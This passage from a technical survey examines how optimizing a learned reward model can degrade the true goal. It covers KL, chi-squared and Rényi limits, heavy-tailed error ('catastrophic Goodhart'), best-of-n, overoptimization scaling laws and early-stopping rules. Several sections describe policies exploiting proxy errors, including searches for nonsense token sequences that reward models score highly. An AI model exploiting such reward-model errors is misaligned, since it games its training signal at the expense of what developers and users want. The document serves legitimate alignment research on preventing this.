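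An assumption about the goal's form helps here too. Liu and colleagues also trained a version on the assumption that the goal is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. Its worst case among such goals was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator. When they let the goal depend on features left out of training, these figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

The worst-case scores also exclude trajectories that pass through states and actions the reference policy never visits, because the score under the worst possible goal has no lower limit there. In traffic, the policy with the chi-squared penalty spent about 0.04% of its time in these unvisited places, while the robust policy spent no detectable time there. On the tomatoes, the robust policy spent about 0.001% of its time in them. Training the visit-detecting network for longer also made the chi-squared policy more cautious.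 On the tomatoes, its worst case among visited places was then better than the robust policy's (−1.09 against −1.37), but it spent three times as long as the robust policy in unvisited ones. By the paper's formula, the robust policy is safer only if something in those unvisited places could be worse than about −13,500 standard deviations.

Choosing r is also difficult because it depends on how the proxy relates to the goal, which nobody knows. Liu and colleagues therefore trained policies with different values of r and kept the one with the best worst case. In the tomato task, they tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Five of the resulting policies beat the reference policy's true score of 5.96, and the other four scored about 1 or less. Because the results are so sensitive to a number nobody can observe, the method needs a separate check on the goal before anyone relies on it.

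### Low test error and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on test data, but what they care about is regret, which is how far the goal ends up below the best achievable value. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues call the combination of low test error and high regret an "error-regret mismatch". They prove that a low enough test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions still allow the mismatch.

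Both halves of this result are easy to see when the optimizer picks a single outcome. Suppose the average size of the error on test data is ε, and every outcome has a probability of at least p in that data. The optimizer picks outcome a because the proxy ranks it at least as high as the truly best outcome b. Since M(a) ≥ M(b), the regret G(b) − G(a) is at most ξ(a) − ξ(b). These two outcomes alone contribute at least p times the size of their combined errors to ε, so

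regret ≤ ε/p.

If goal values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.001, the regret is at most 0.1 when every outcome has a probability of at least 1%. When the rarest outcome has a probability of 0.1%, the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible regret. A language model can write so many different answers that most have a tiny probability, so no realistic test error is low enough to make this bound useful.

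The optimizer's divergence from the data gives a less drastic bound. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the average proxy score after optimization differs from the average goal value by at most

√(1 + χ²) · (root mean squared error on the training distribution).

They call the first factor the coverage coefficient. It is infinite if the trained model gives answers that had no chance of appearing in the training data, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

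Tang and colleagues also show that this coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for a change in prompts and one for a change in answers. For example, suppose medical questions make up 1% of the prompts in the reward model's data but 10% of the prompts from real users. The factor for prompts is then 1.35. For best-of-100, the factor for answers is at most 7.1, so together they can multiply the error by up to 9.6, and a root mean squared error of 0.05 could become an average error of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. To use the bound, a developer would also have to know the error on the training data, which comparisons between pairs of answers don't measure directly.

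### When the improvement lies outside the support

No bound that limits the optimizer instead of assuming something about the goal can give a guarantee when the only way to improve is to do something the base policy never does. In that case, the density ratio and the chi-squared divergence are infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and no better inequality could remove it, because the data are equally compatible with a goal for which the new behavior is a disaster.

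The problem is almost as serious when good outcomes are merely rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, 2026) measure how easily a language model finds the best answers by its response coverage, which is the number of attempts it needs on average to produce one, averaged over prompts. They show that if this number is C, best-of-n misses the best answer with probability at most C/n. Their result assumes that the reward is the goal, so the highest-scoring answer is the best.

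With an imperfect proxy, the same large n can also make rare bad answers much more likely. If C is 1,000, it takes 10,000 draws to bring the bound on misses down to 10%, which can also make a harmful answer up to 10,000 times as likely. An optimizer that can turn a one-in-a-thousand answer into its usual answer must be able to raise some probabilities a thousandfold, and only the proxy determines which ones.

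Training can also make a model lose good answers that it could easily produce at the start. Huang and colleagues construct a case where C is at most 6 for the base model. During policy-gradient training, C becomes exponentially large before it recovers, even though the average reward rises at every step. A KL penalty that ties the model to the base model doesn't prevent this, but it helps to reset the penalty repeatedly so that it ties the model to its own most recent version.

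Resetting the anchor is riskier with a proxy, because each reset moves the anchor further from the distribution on which people tested the proxy. If each stage can make an answer at most 10 times as likely, three stages can make it up to 1,000 times as likely. Developers would need to retest the proxy on the model's new answers after each reset.

Improvements outside the support also require new tests. Suppose a hospital wants to switch all its patients to a treatment it has never used. If it first gives the treatment to a random 1% of patients, the treatment enters the reference distribution, and switching everyone has a chi-squared divergence of 99. The hospital then has to subtract about 10 standard deviations of the proxy's error from the proxy's gain. If the pilot covers 25% of patients, the divergence is 3, and the hospital has to subtract only about 1.7 standard deviations. A larger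 pilot gives a better guarantee afterwards, but the pilot itself has no guarantee, and a larger one exposes more patients if the treatment turns out to be harmful.

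## Does a limit on KL divergence make optimization safe?

A limit on KL divergence caps how much the proxy's mean error can grow if the error has a light tail, but if the tail is heavy, the mean error can grow by any amount even under a very strict limit.

The KL penalty that chatbot developers usually apply measures divergence from a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training. According to Kwa and colleagues, its main purpose is to keep the model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors should be small. The penalty is also easy to estimate, because a language model gives a probability for every token it writes. Developers can average the log ratio of the new model's probabilities to the reference model's over a sample of answers. Some adjust the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target, which makes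 it work much like a limit.

### The guarantee for light tails

The guarantee comes from the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of the outcome:

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[e^f].

To prove it, let R be the distribution proportional to P·e^f. Then KL(Q‖R) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + log E_P[e^f], and a KL divergence is never negative.

Now suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, meaning that for every number t

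log E_P[e^(t(ξ − E_P[ξ]))] ≤ t²σ²/2.

Gaussian error with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly, and any other error that meets it has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Setting f = t(ξ − E_P[ξ]) in the entropy inequality, with a budget of K nats, and dividing by a positive t gives

E_Q[ξ] − E_P[ξ] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). By the accounting identity,

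gain in G ≥ gain in M − σ√(2K).

The bound holds even when the error depends on the goal. In the school whose exam errors have a standard deviation of 5, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, so the mean error can grow by at most 13.4 points. The proxy gains 28.0 points, so the goal must gain at least 14.6. The chi-squared bound guaranteed no gain here because it uses only the error's standard deviation and must allow for heavy tails.

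*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies the same steps to the goal itself. If the goal G is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_G, no policy within K nats of the reference can raise its mean by more than σ_G√(2K). The same argument applied to −G shows that no such policy can lower the mean by more than that either, however bad the proxy is.

The scale σ can be much larger than the error's standard deviation. In the four-outcome example, the standard deviation is 0.95, but the smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian condition is 8.1, because outcome D is rare and its error is huge. Maximization with λ = 2 produced a KL divergence of 0.25 nats and raised the mean error by 1.63. The correct limit on that increase is 5.7. Using 0.95 as σ would give a limit of 0.67, which the actual increase exceeds.

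### How heavy tails break it

If the error has a heavy upper tail, the average of e^(tξ) is infinite for every positive t, so the entropy inequality gives no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that no limit exists when the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean. For any target score and any KL budget above zero, some policy within the budget has a mean proxy score above the target.

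The theorem assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the score depends only on the final state. Language models meet both conditions, since each step adds a token and the reward model scores the finished text. The theorem makes no assumption about how the error is related to the goal.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a number c and a much larger threshold t. Multiply the probabilities of all outcomes with M > t by the same factor, so that they add up to c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. The outcomes above t all score more than t, so the mean proxy score rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

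(c/t) · log[1/P(M > t)].

Because the tail is heavy, this logarithm grows more slowly than t. As t increases, the KL divergence therefore approaches zero while the gain stays at c or more. If c also grows with t, but slowly enough, the divergence still approaches zero and the gain grows without limit.

For example, suppose P(M > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1, which gives a mean score of 2. Scores above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹². Raising this to 0.1% makes those outcomes a billion times as likely, at a cost of

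0.001 × log(10⁹) + 0.999 × log(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats.

Moving 0.1% of the probability to outcomes above one million, which score two million on average, raises the mean score by about 2,000. Moving a millionth of the probability to scores above one billion gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, P(M > t) = e^(−t), raising the mean by 2,000 through a 0.1% chance of very high scores would require a KL divergence of about 2,000 nats.

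If the outcomes above one million are no better than the others, G doesn't improve and the whole increase in the proxy is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The mean of G need not fall far below its value under the reference model. If G lies between 0 and 1, moving 0.1% of the probability can't lower its mean by more than 0.001. But if G = −M, so that G itself has a heavy lower tail, the same move lowers its mean by 2,000.

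The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the proxy score and the divergence will more likely both grow without limit, which could still improve performance on the goal. They are more pessimistic about a fixed budget. In their toy model, an AI can improve its ordinary answers, exploit the proxy more often, or make each exploit more extreme. In the t⁻² example, moving the 0.1% from scores above one million to scores above two million raises the mean by another 2,000 and the divergence by only 0.0014 nats. Optimization therefore tends to use the budget on more extreme exploits rather than better answers.

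### When the error is light-tailed and independent

Kwa and colleagues also prove a converse. If the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, the goal has no upper limit, and the proxy score has a continuous distribution, then the mean goal value under the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks toward zero.

This is because e^(M/λ) = e^(G/λ) · e^(ξ/λ). When G and ξ are independent, the optimizer reweights each separately, so G ends up with the same distribution as if the optimizer had maximized G itself with the same λ. The error only uses part of the KL budget (20% in the school example).

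The theorem requires slightly lighter tails than its wording suggests. Laplace error counts as light-tailed, but if the error ξ has scale 1 and the KL penalty has weight λ ≤ 1, the average of e^(ξ/λ) is infinite and no best policy exists. With the same error and a KL limit instead of a penalty, the mean of a standard Gaussian goal levels off at 1, as it does under threshold selection.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which needs explaining if real reward models have light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues' explanation is that the error in those models depended on the goal, with large errors tending to occur on bad answers. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested, but dependence seems likelier. Heavy tails also remain a gap in newer theory. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under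 Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning with an imperfect model of the reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails for future work.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Because a reward model's error can't be observed directly, Kwa and colleagues studied the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

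One tool was the Hill estimator, which takes the k highest scores, divides each by the next score below that group, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail follows t^(−a), the estimate settles near 1/a, so a tail of t⁻² gives 0.5. On the Llama texts, the estimate never settled, and the scores looked roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a Gaussian's, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest scores but fluctuated when lower scores were included.

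Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chatbot was about −1,340. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot, as much as choosing the best of 1.7 million answers, and would raise the mean score by only about 0.02.

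These tests suggest light tails, but they measure only M, which could in principle be light-tailed because heavy tails in G and ξ cancel out. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. Sampling can also miss rare faults. Suppose one answer in a million triggers a fault and scores one billion. A sample of 16,000 has a 98% chance of missing it, yet raising its probability to 0.1% requires only 0.006 nats of KL divergence and adds about a million to the mean score. These scores are bounded, so their tail is technically light, but a KL limit is still practically useless here.

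Estimating a tail from a sample is also error-prone. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four language models. For a power law, this index is 1/a. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The original scores, which were limited to between 0 and 1, gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After a transformation that removed the limits, the indices were between −0.18 and 0. A difference between two models appeared at one threshold but vanished at nearby ones.

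Zhou calculates that distinguishing two indices 0.1 apart takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each sample. The top 5% of Kwa and colleagues' Llama sample contains only 800. An index of zero also wouldn't rule out tails heavy enough for the KL theorem to apply, because log-normal distributions have an index of zero and tails that heavy. Kwa and colleagues also compared the scores with an exponential distribution, and that comparison is more relevant to a KL limit.

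Newer measurements for ordinary text are similar. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to score a small language model's attempts at competition mathematics. In all nine additional cases it examined, the top 20% of scores fitted a Gaussian tail, although the rest of the distribution didn't look Gaussian.

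Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) got a different result from the same reward model in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a language model to find token sequences that Skywork scored highly, even if they were nonsense as text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian's. This doesn't prove that the tail is heavy in the strict sense, but it shows that a test on ordinary answers can miss what an optimizer will find.

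### Best-of-n at the same divergence

Best-of-n can have a far larger KL divergence than the construction above without producing the same result, because it makes no outcome more than n times as likely. The table compares the two when P(M > t) = t⁻².

| Procedure | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | Chance of a score above one million | Mean proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 2 |
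| Heavy-tail construction | 0.02 | 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻³ | 2,002 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 17.7 |

In the heavy-tailed case, an optimizer limited only to a KL divergence of 3.6 nats could reach any mean score, however high, while best-of-100 reaches 17.7. With light tails, best-of-100 comes close to the maximum for its KL divergence. If scores are Gaussian, it raises the mean by 2.51 standard deviations, and the most that any policy can achieve with the same KL divergence is 2.69.

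Zhang and colleagues extend the comparison to sub-Weibull tails, which decay at least as fast as e^(−(t/C)^θ) for some scale C, up to a constant factor. These tails are heavy when θ is below 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that best-of-n then raises the mean score by at most order (log n)^(1/θ). For example, if P(M > t) = e^(−√t), so that θ = ½, the mean score is 2, best-of-100 averages 28.5 and best-of-10,000 averages 97.4. The same bound applies to the error if its tail is sub-Weibull. The result doesn't cover power laws. With the t⁻² tail, the mean grows much faster, roughly in proportion to √n.

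The cap on KL divergence only slows the growth in error. When the error is heavy-tailed and independent of a light-tailed goal, the gain in the goal still disappears as n grows.

To get similar protection in training, Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is greater than 1:

D_α(Q‖P) = log E_P[(Q/P)^α] / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. The heavy-tail construction has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 13.8, compared with only 3.9 for best-of-100.

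Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a chatbot on a small reward model and evaluating it with a stronger one. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. With the KL penalty, the score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. But the experiment used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so some of the stability may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

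### Soft best-of-n

A softer version of best-of-n draws N answers and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(βM). It is the same as best-of-n when β is infinite and returns an ordinary answer when β is 0. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyze it for proxy and goal values between 0 and R. Their argument implies that no density ratio exceeds

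N / [1 + (N − 1)·e^(−βR)],

which is always below e^(βR). With βR = 5, no answer becomes more than 148 times as likely, however many the developer draws.

They also bound the regret. Let C_M be 1 divided by the reference probability of the answers with the highest proxy score, and C_G the same for the answers that are truly best. The regret is at most

√ε_β · (√C_M + √C_G) + R·√(2·log[1 + (C_M − 1)/N]) + log(C_G)/β.

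Here ε_β = (1/β)·log E_P[e^(βξ²)], which rises from the mean squared error at β = 0 to the largest squared error as β grows. A small β makes the method less sensitive to rare large errors but also less likely to pick the best answers, which is why the last term grows.

Suppose R = 1, C_M = C_G = 100, and the proxy is wrong by 0.05 on one answer in 1,000 and right on the rest. As N grows, the regret bound for best-of-n approaches 1, which is uninformative. With β = 50, the bound for the soft version approaches 0.12. This doesn't show that the soft version does better, because with enough draws, best-of-n picks the answer with the highest proxy score, and its regret is then at most twice the largest error, or 0.10.

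The experiment is more persuasive. Aminian and colleagues had a small language model answer prompts from a safety test set and used another language model to judge the answers. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N. Sampling answers with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top one, reduced the decline.

### Which limit suits which tail

How strict a limit has to be depends on which averages of the error are finite. Hölder's inequality, a generalization of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

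growth in mean error ≤ (E_P[(Q/P)^α])^(1/α) · (E_P[|ξ − E_P[ξ]|^b])^(1/b), with b = α/(α − 1).

A limit on the Rényi divergence of order α bounds the first factor. For an error with tail t^(−a), the second factor is finite only if b < a, or equivalently α > a/(a − 1). The order must therefore be above 1.5 for a t⁻³ tail and above 2 for a t⁻² tail. A chi-squared limit corresponds to order 2, so it isn't quite enough for the t⁻² tail.

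| Upper tail of the error | KL limit of K nats | Rényi limit of order α | Density ratio capped at n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian | Growth of at most σ√(2K) | Bounded | Bounded |
| Exponential | Bounded, roughly in proportion to K when K is large | Bounded | Bounded |
| Log-normal, or e^(−t^θ) with θ < 1 | No bound | Bounded for every α > 1 | Bounded |
| Power law t^(−a) with a > 1 | No bound | Bounded if α > a/(a − 1) | Bounded |

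A cap on the density ratio is the safest choice when the tail is unknown, since it needs only a finite mean. But stricter limits can also prevent useful gains. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared ways of choosing among up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n, which corresponds to a KL penalty, typically improved accuracy and then reduced it. A method based on a chi-squared penalty avoided the decline but stopped improving early. A method that estimated the tail for each prompt and adjusted the penalty also avoided the decline, and it reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared method. These results aren't evidence about heavy tails as defined here, because the paper scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum.

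Another option is to change the proxy so that a KL limit works. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and game-playing systems often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. The bound must be tight, because a reward between 0 and 2 million can have a σ as high as one million, which would allow the mean error to grow by about 200,000 at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. Clipping also creates errors when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

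## How far can a proxy be optimized before the goal stops improving?

The proxy's score keeps rising after the goal has peaked, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Finding the stopping point requires either some measurements of the goal or an assumption about how much the proxy and the goal differ. The amount of data used to build the proxy also limits how much the goal can improve.

Most research on this question starts from the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimized proxies of many sizes while a fixed gold model stood in for the goal. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in the mean gold score closely followed two curves:

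- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method, and must be estimated from measured gold scores. The α term is the early improvement, which grows with √KL, as does the maximum gain any policy can achieve on a Gaussian goal. The β term is the loss that eventually outweighs the early improvement.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper mistakenly gives this position, α/(2β), as the maximum gold score.) The gain returns to zero, and net harm begins, at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 4 nats, or best-of-147, and net harm begins at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. On the reinforcement learning curve, net harm begins at about 7.4 times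 the KL divergence of the peak.

A developer could use the best-of-n curve to predict the peak from measurements at modest amounts of optimization. In the same example, human raters would measure a gain of about 0.74 at best-of-6 and 0.94 at best-of-25, and those two numbers determine α and β. But if the raters measured 0.90 instead of 0.94, the predicted peak would move from best-of-147 to about best-of-60.

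Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning curve near the start, where its slope is infinite. Still, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. That paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

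These are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a very small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### Why a KL budget doesn't transfer between methods

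OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting model before the true objective began to fall. That limit isn't safe for best-of-n, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score, their stand-in for the true objective, and to reach the point where further optimization lowers it. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

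In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. It made training settle at a smaller divergence but didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Larger proxies, more data and repeated training

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every proxy size, and the improvement came from a smaller β. Making the chatbot larger had much less effect. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

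More preference data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. Random guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.693, and one training pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

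Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new proxy to them. Suppose they split a total distance d into k equal stages with a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · [α − β·log(d/k)] = d(α − β·log d) + βd·log k.

The extra term is the benefit of replacing the proxy, and it also moves the peak k times as far out. These gains can't continue forever, because the curve no longer holds for very short stages. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it.

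### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026 from a simple selection problem. Each possible answer has an independent Gaussian goal value with standard deviation σ_G, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has N comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing their goal values. The optimizer sees the results and picks an answer that suits the prompt, while staying within K nats of a base policy that ignores goal values. Its average gain in the goal is then at most

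σ_G · √(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pN)}).

The K part is the KL limit from the previous section. For the data part, N comparisons involve at most 2N answers. The optimizer has no information about other answers, so picking an answer outside the data gives no gain on average. Of the answers in the data, at most 2pN suit the prompt on average. At best, the optimizer picks the best of these, and the highest of that many Gaussian values is on average at most σ_G·√(2·log(1 + 2pN)) above the mean.

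Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. The optimizer can compare every pair in a group of about √(2N) answers, which takes N comparisons and gives their full ranking. It can then pick the best of the roughly p√(2N) answers that suit the prompt. Since log √N is half of log N, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when K and p√(2N) are large. Noisy comparisons give the same growth rate.

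In practice, the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pN). If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and reaching that limit takes at least 8.7 nats. With three million comparisons, the limit is 4.7 standard deviations and reaching it takes at least 11.0 nats. Ten times as much data adds only 12% to the possible gain. Developers don't know p, however, so they can use this rule to decide how fast to increase a budget that already works, but not to set the first one.

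This bound levels off as K increases, but measured gold scores can fall, which the theory doesn't explain. In the construction that gets close to the limit, an answer's proxy score is its expected goal value given the comparisons. The mean proxy score then equals the mean goal value for every policy that relies only on those comparisons, so extra optimization can't lower the goal value. A real reward model's scores aren't exact expectations, so optimizing past the budget can lower it.

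### Testing the data rule

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest mean gold score it reached at any n. They then fitted a + b·√(log N) to these peaks.

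The fit was very good. R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, was 0.992 for the smallest proxy and between 0.947 and 0.992 across all ten combinations of proxy size, noise and optimization method, even though the noise changed about a third of the labels. Curves proportional to N or √N fitted much worse.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, plain log N had an R² of 0.990, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the square root. Over this range of data the two curves are almost the same shape. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better by a statistically significant margin when labels were noiseless, but each fit used only ten trained models. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, 300 comparisons at a time, so it also can't separate the effect of more data from that of more varied data.

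These fits describe the height of each peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs or how fast the goal falls afterwards. They support the claim that the achievable gain grows very slowly with data, but they don't directly test the advice about the budget. A developer would also have trouble reaching the peak, because Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to locate it.

### The geometry of a turning point

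Karwowski and colleagues explain why the goal falls for agents that act over many steps. They treat a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each corner represents a policy that never randomizes. Let θ be the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the goal rise fastest, after removing any part that no change of policy can affect.

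A θ below 90° doesn't guarantee that the goal keeps improving, because the optimization path can turn at the polytope's faces, where some probability has reached 0 or 1. For the robot that mops and vacuums, the polytope is a square and the proxy's direction is (2, 1). Once mopping reaches its maximum, the path turns and only vacuuming can increase. Further optimization then helps the owner only if more vacuuming does, which can't be determined from the proxy.

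The stopping rule assumes the worst. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The goal's direction could lie up to θ away from the proxy's, on the opposite side from the step, which puts it at an angle of φ + θ to the step. The step would lower such a goal if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. Since the proxy's gain per unit of distance is its maximum slope times cos φ, the rule is to stop when

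slope of the proxy < sin θ · (maximum slope).

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's slope never increases along a path of steepest ascent. The polytope is convex, so if a later stretch were steeper, the optimizer could have moved straight toward it earlier. Once the slope falls below the threshold, it therefore stays below it, and stopping at that point gives the best result on the path under the worst possible goal.

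With θ = 36.9°, the robot's threshold is 0.6 × √5 = 1.34. The proxy's slope is √5, or 2.24, on the first stretch and 1 on the second, so it falls below the threshold at the turn and the rule stops the robot there. One goal at this angle gives 2.2 points for mopping and −0.4 for vacuuming. Its value rises from 0.9 to 1.9 at the turn and would fall to 1.8 if the robot continued. Another goal at the same angle gives 1 point for mopping and 2 for vacuuming. Its value rises from 1.5 to 2.5 at the turn and would reach 3 if the robot continued, so stopping loses a third of the possible gain.

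### What stopping early costs

In the simulations described earlier, the rule prevented every fall. The table shows how much of the goal's value it lost on average. Where there are two figures, they come from two ways of varying optimization strength.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 10% | 0.1% |
| Decision trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid worlds | 29–31% | 21–22% |
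| Grid worlds with one penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid worlds with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

In four out of five cases the goal would not have fallen, so stopping early could only lose value. Even where the goal would have fallen, stopping early often gave up more improvement than the decline it prevented. Based on a line fitted to those cases, stopping breaks even when the goal would have fallen by about 21% of its full range, although the line explains only 23% of the variation. The stopping rule therefore suits cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement, as Karwowski and colleagues say.

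The rule also requires an upper limit on θ. In the simulations both reward functions were known, so θ was too. If a designer sets the limit too high, the rule still keeps the goal from falling but stops optimization sooner than necessary. If the limit is too low, the goal can fall as far as it would have without the rule. With the robot, a designer who believed θ was at most 20° would set the threshold at 0.76 and let the robot continue past the turn, regardless of how much the owner valued vacuuming.

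Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the rule to decide when to ask for more information, so that the designer seeks expert judgments only when they could change the next step. The optimizer runs until it reaches the threshold, the designer consults experts to narrow the range of possible goals, and the optimizer continues with the smaller angle. They prove that this process reaches the best policy if the estimates of the goal keep improving toward the truth.

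### Errors that do no harm

The angle treats the proxy's errors as one overall distance, but some errors have no effect on training and others improve it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* examined which outputs become more likely under policy gradient. In its simplest case, where no two outputs share features, each output has an adjustable score called a logit that determines its probability. The logit changes at the rate

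(probability of the output) × (its proxy score − the current average proxy score).

Training makes an output with a below-average proxy score less likely. How wrong that score is matters little, unless the output is one of the best. Errors on very unlikely outputs also matter little, because an output's probability changes at a rate proportional to that probability. The proof for unlikely outputs covers a limited amount of training, and the highest output probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

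Scoring a mediocre output too low can speed up training when that output starts out much more likely than the best one. Suppose the best output is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and the rest are worth −1. The average is −0.62. If the proxy is exactly right, the best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The mediocre output soon has most of the probability, and training almost stops because so little variation is left to learn from. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, its logit falls from the start, and the best output becomes the most likely without that delay. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is unlikely enough at first.

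By the same logic, giving a bad output an undeserved middling score can stall training even if another output scores higher on the proxy.

The harm an error does therefore depends on the optimizer and where it starts. With enough draws, best-of-n will find a rare output with a mistakenly high score, while a short run of policy gradient may barely change that output's probability. The result also weakens an assumption behind the stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow steepest ascent in the space of visit counts. Steepest ascent there would favor the best output over the mediocre one from the first step, but policy gradient does the opposite here.

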